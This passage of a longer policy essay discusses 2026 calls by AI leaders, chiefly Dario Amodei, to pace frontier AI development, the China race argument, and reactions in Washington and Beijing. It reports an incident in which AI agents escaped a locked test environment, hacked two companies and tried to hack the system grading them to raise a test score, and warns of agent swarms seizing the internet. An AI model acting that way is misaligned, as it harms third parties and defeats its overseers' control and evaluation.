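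A refusal to build frontier AI is also harder to negotiate than a refusal of particular uses. Anthropic could agree to everything except two uses, and its defenders could support a modest, "honest and upfront" list of limits. A researcher who thinks that people will lose control of superintelligence can't compromise with the government in the same way, because no limit on its uses would remove the danger. The closest example of a collective objection of this kind is the July 2026 letter in which AI company employees asked for help slowing development. They didn't say they would stop work, so nobody yet knows how the government or their colleagues would treat a large group of researchers who did.

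## The 2026 call to slow down and what became of the China argument

In 2026 several leaders who had cited a rival to justify building AI quickly called for slower development. One of them was Dario Amodei, who in January had seen no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop. He kept the argument about China but now used it to set a limit on how far democracies could safely slow down.

### The July letter

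Anthropic had said in early June that a global slowdown in frontier AI would "likely be a good thing" and that it wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). A few weeks earlier, it had published its case that democracies must lead in AI.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause training. He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development"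 to give society time to prepare.

A week after the disclosure, employees of frontier companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the AI research themselves. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers on the first day, including people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 on 2 August, and it was nearly 1,400 by mid-September.

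Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers asked only for mechanisms for a future slowdown, not for anyone to change pace yet. Signing also carried little risk at work, since Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed, whereas the Google employees who protested against Project Maven in 2018 were opposing their managers. The July letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders were worried, but weaker evidence that they would give anything up.

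Someone who firmly believed that democracies must build advanced AI before China could still have signed the 2026 call, because the signers asked for an international effort, not for America to slow down while China carried on.

### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September Amodei asked for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and he feared this acceleration could outrun people's ability to understand and control them.

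His other reason was the OpenAI incident, in which agents had attacked targets without being asked to and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He said milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

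He did not want companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each one safe, and to let outsiders confirm that they had. His plan has three steps, which countries and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
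2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. In his view, trying to learn about dangerous AI from the models of that period would have been like trying to learn about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

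*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, xAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all publicly supported going slower together the same day. In 2015, Altman had told Musk that someone other than Google should build advanced AI first. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken against a slowdown two days before the three men supported one.

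Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, explain that even after agreeing in general to slow down, the companies would still have to decide what counts as a slower pace. They could, for example, limit the abilities of new models or the share of compute that goes into developing them. Three days after the essay, Leicht had heard little detailed discussion of this from the rest of the industry.

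Amodei (2026) added some detail in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block risky training. The law would also make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

### Slowing by no more than the lead

Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei would let democracies slow down by no more than American companies' lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, China could pull ahead, and Amodei writes that it would then be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

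To make room for caution in AI development, Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of China. He would also crack down on smuggling, on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and on distillation. According to a passage quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), such measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

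However, most estimates put the American lead at four to nine months, less than the extra year or two Amodei wants. Three waits of 90 days would use up even a nine-month lead if China didn't wait too. Companies could do other useful work during each wait, so the real delay might be shorter. But the chip controls are supposed to widen the lead over three to five years, and the swarm Amodei fears could arrive in six to 12 months.

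Using up the whole lead would also produce the close race that Amodei has warned about since 2025. Even the six-month delay in his earlier example would leave only two months of an eight-month lead.

Slower American progress would gain time by giving Chinese labs less to copy, and Parrack thinks America's advantage in compute makes pacing feasible despite its short lead in models. The remaining way to get more time is an agreement with China, so the global step in Amodei's plan may matter more than its position at the end suggests.

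### Whether this limits the race argument

Amodei thinks it is enough for democracies to stay ahead of China, and that they should use any spare time for safety. He rejects the common conclusion from the China argument that they must go as fast as they can. He said much the same in 2025, but hoped for a bigger lead first. Now he wants a law that would make American companies use the lead they have. In the second essay he also says that Anthropic's strategy aims to set an example that other companies will copy, and denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

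But he still puts the rivalry with China ahead of the danger. Under his limit, democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, however dangerous the next model is. If China caught up, they could not slow down at all without an agreement, even if they had just found their newest system was twice as risky as the last. In the formal models, by contrast, hurrying can add enough danger to make racing a mistake.

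Amodei's November essay shows the same tension. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the same sentence he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He doesn't explain what should happen if American companies can't build it safely and China is about to build it anyway. The sensible answer is probably that an uncontrollable system is no use to anyone, as Max Tegmark has argued all along.

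Bauschard, who writes about AI and education and accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, notices another inconsistency. Amodei fears that AI will escape human control when he discusses safety, but assumes it will obey the Chinese government when he discusses China. Amodei answers that China's projects would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", but might avoid them and dominate everyone. The worry is coherent, but it is odd to credit American companies with such care in an essay about an American company whose agents had just hacked two others.

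The call to slow down is some evidence that Amodei is sincere. If he used the China argument only to quiet his own doubts or fend off regulators, he had little reason to propose strict regulation of his own company. Dave Karpf is more suspicious in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning, and a leader has less to lose if everyone slows down. In a newsletter summarising the argument, he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

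### The argument in Washington

Critics quickly used the China argument against Amodei. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who had just said that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that America couldn't have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

Amodei had not proposed a moratorium, and his plan allows no slowdown that would put China ahead. A better objection is that nobody can measure the lead to within a few months, so a government that tried to slow down by the full length of the lead could easily fall behind. The American law would not bind Chinese companies, and the chip controls might fail. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

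According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei responds in his November essay that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. To restrain China, Amodei backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Mowshowitz supports all three but thinks Anthropic's own safety standards are still "woefully inadequate" and that the company is racing to superintelligence, whatever it calls its strategy.

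David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is reasonable, because Anthropic can pay for audits more easily than a small competitor can, and tighter chip controls would hold back its Chinese rivals. But Amodei wants to let the government block Anthropic's own training runs. He also opposes using a federal law to stop states from passing stricter ones, whereas a company that had captured the federal regulator would usually want to avoid separate regulation by 50 states.

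Trump's position shifted. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Two weeks later he signed voluntary commitments with AI companies, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave America far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). Taken literally, that would allow more slowing than Amodei does, though one remark shouldn't be read as policy. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

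By then Trump and Amodei agreed that AI needed some safeguards and that America had to stay ahead, but they disagreed about whether companies could provide the safeguards voluntarily. This disagreement matters for pacing because a company that slows down voluntarily can lose customers to one that doesn't. Leicht and Singer note that antitrust law might even let the president stop companies from agreeing on a slower pace.

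### Beijing's reply

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered Amodei on 14 September, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

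China's commerce ministry made remarks about American "technological hegemony" on 9 September, three days before Amodei published his essay. It was responding to American accusations of distillation, but Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, presented the remarks as a response to the essay. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry defended distillation as a normal practice and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies. It also said China was willing to hold constructive talks about AI risks.

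Chinese commentators questioned Amodei's motives much as Karpf had. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said a company gains importance and value when people see its technology as deciding the future of nations. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes analysts who thought Amodei and his opponents in Washington both wanted to contain China. One of them, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running".

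These statements to a state newspaper are a poor guide to what Chinese experts think in private. If America wants China's help with safety while cutting off its compute, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" But her question applies whatever anyone's motives are. Amodei would say that the controls give China a reason to negotiate, but they also give it grounds to suspect that any agreement is meant to keep it behind.

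Beijing's refusal may not last. Singer thinks it had more to do with geopolitics than with a settled view of AI, and that it could change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. China's minister of state security had recently called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that people in Chinese technology and policy circles, much like their American counterparts, were sceptical of a slowdown but had not rejected it. This evidence does not fit the belief that China would "simply keep going" or the hope that it would quickly follow an American example.

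### The incident channel

American and Chinese officials were already discussing AI during trade negotiations in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, the White House announced a channel for the two countries to contact each other about AI incidents. The two countries also set up a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next high-level exchange due by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).

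This was much less than an agreement to slow down. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Beijing made no immediate comment on the White House's account. Xi sounded more worried about loss of control than Trump did on that occasion. He said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump kept dismissing the idea that it could threaten humanity.

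Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep people in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the talks had not taken place. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. Neither seems to have announced any results by the start of December.

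A working channel could still be useful. If a swarm of American agents attacked Chinese computers, Chinese officials might take it for an act of war, and a quick call could prevent a dangerous mistake. But the channel wouldn't show either side how fast the other was developing AI, which an agreement on pacing would require. Officials can evidently hold the race view and negotiate at the same time. Amodei had cited Bessent in September as someone who saw a Chinese lead as a grave danger, and two months later Bessent was explaining the talks with Beijing.

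### "Not a safe AI company"

Scientists outside Anthropic still criticised the company after it asked for a slowdown. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision in February to drop its commitments to pause on its own. The signers included Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026). The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

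This looks more like professional stigma than anything else in the record so far. Respected people publicly attached a bad label to a named company. But they were judging the company, not its individual employees, and they had little power over anyone's job. They also signed for different reasons, since some were safety researchers and others wanted AI to develop faster. An engineer at Anthropic could dismiss the second group's opinion fairly easily.

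The label may hurt more because of how Anthropic recruits. In his November essay, Amodei writes that many of the people it hired joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. Safety made the job respectable to them, and the statement attacks Anthropic's reputation for safety. Someone who stopped believing that Anthropic was especially safe might turn to the China argument and reason that even a careless American company is better than the Communist Party. Nobody has yet asked employees whether this is happening.

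The patriotic argument for building AI has given Anthropic, at least, little protection from criticism. The company had spent years arguing that democracies must lead. The secretary of war accused it of betrayal in February, and more than 1,000 people called it unsafe in November, though all of them knew its position on China.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Internal tests had shown the models were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Axios gave no numbers, so the doubters could be a majority or a vocal minority.

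These doubts are about control, which the China argument doesn't address. The argument may even be a reason not to release models, because Chinese companies can copy a public model's outputs. A patriotic researcher might therefore want to keep the strongest models inside the company and use them to build better ones. Staff were debating this option, which would make pacing harder because outsiders, including China, would struggle to tell whether American companies had slowed down. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The OpenAI agents that hacked two companies in July had escaped from an internal test.

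Both companies said they might slow down. If they do, a researcher who says the work is too dangerous may be repeating company policy, and colleagues will have less reason to treat them as naive about China. Amodei still rejects stopping training altogether because of China, so the same doesn't hold for people who want that.

### A patriotic slowdown

Amodei showed that slowing down can be presented as patriotic. He promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", and he combined it with measures to hold China back. The Franck committee made a similar case in 1945 for delaying a nuclear arms race. Presenting a slowdown this way lets researchers be cautious without leaving the industry or seeming indifferent to the country's defence.

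It may also make an agreement with China harder to reach. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argued that Amodei couldn't expect Beijing to negotiate after he had called it authoritarian and a grave danger. The writer cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more reluctant to cooperate with it against a shared threat. The study wasn't about political leaders, and governments often negotiate with countries they insult. But Guo's reply suggests that the language didn't help.

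This is a practical problem for Amodei's plan, because without China's cooperation the slowdown can last only as long as America's lead. He could instead appeal to patriotism without naming an enemy. A swarm of agents that took over the internet would harm Americans no matter who built it, and protecting the country from that is as much national defence as beating China is. But he would still have to persuade people like Johnson, who think losing to China is the greater danger, that America could safely wait.
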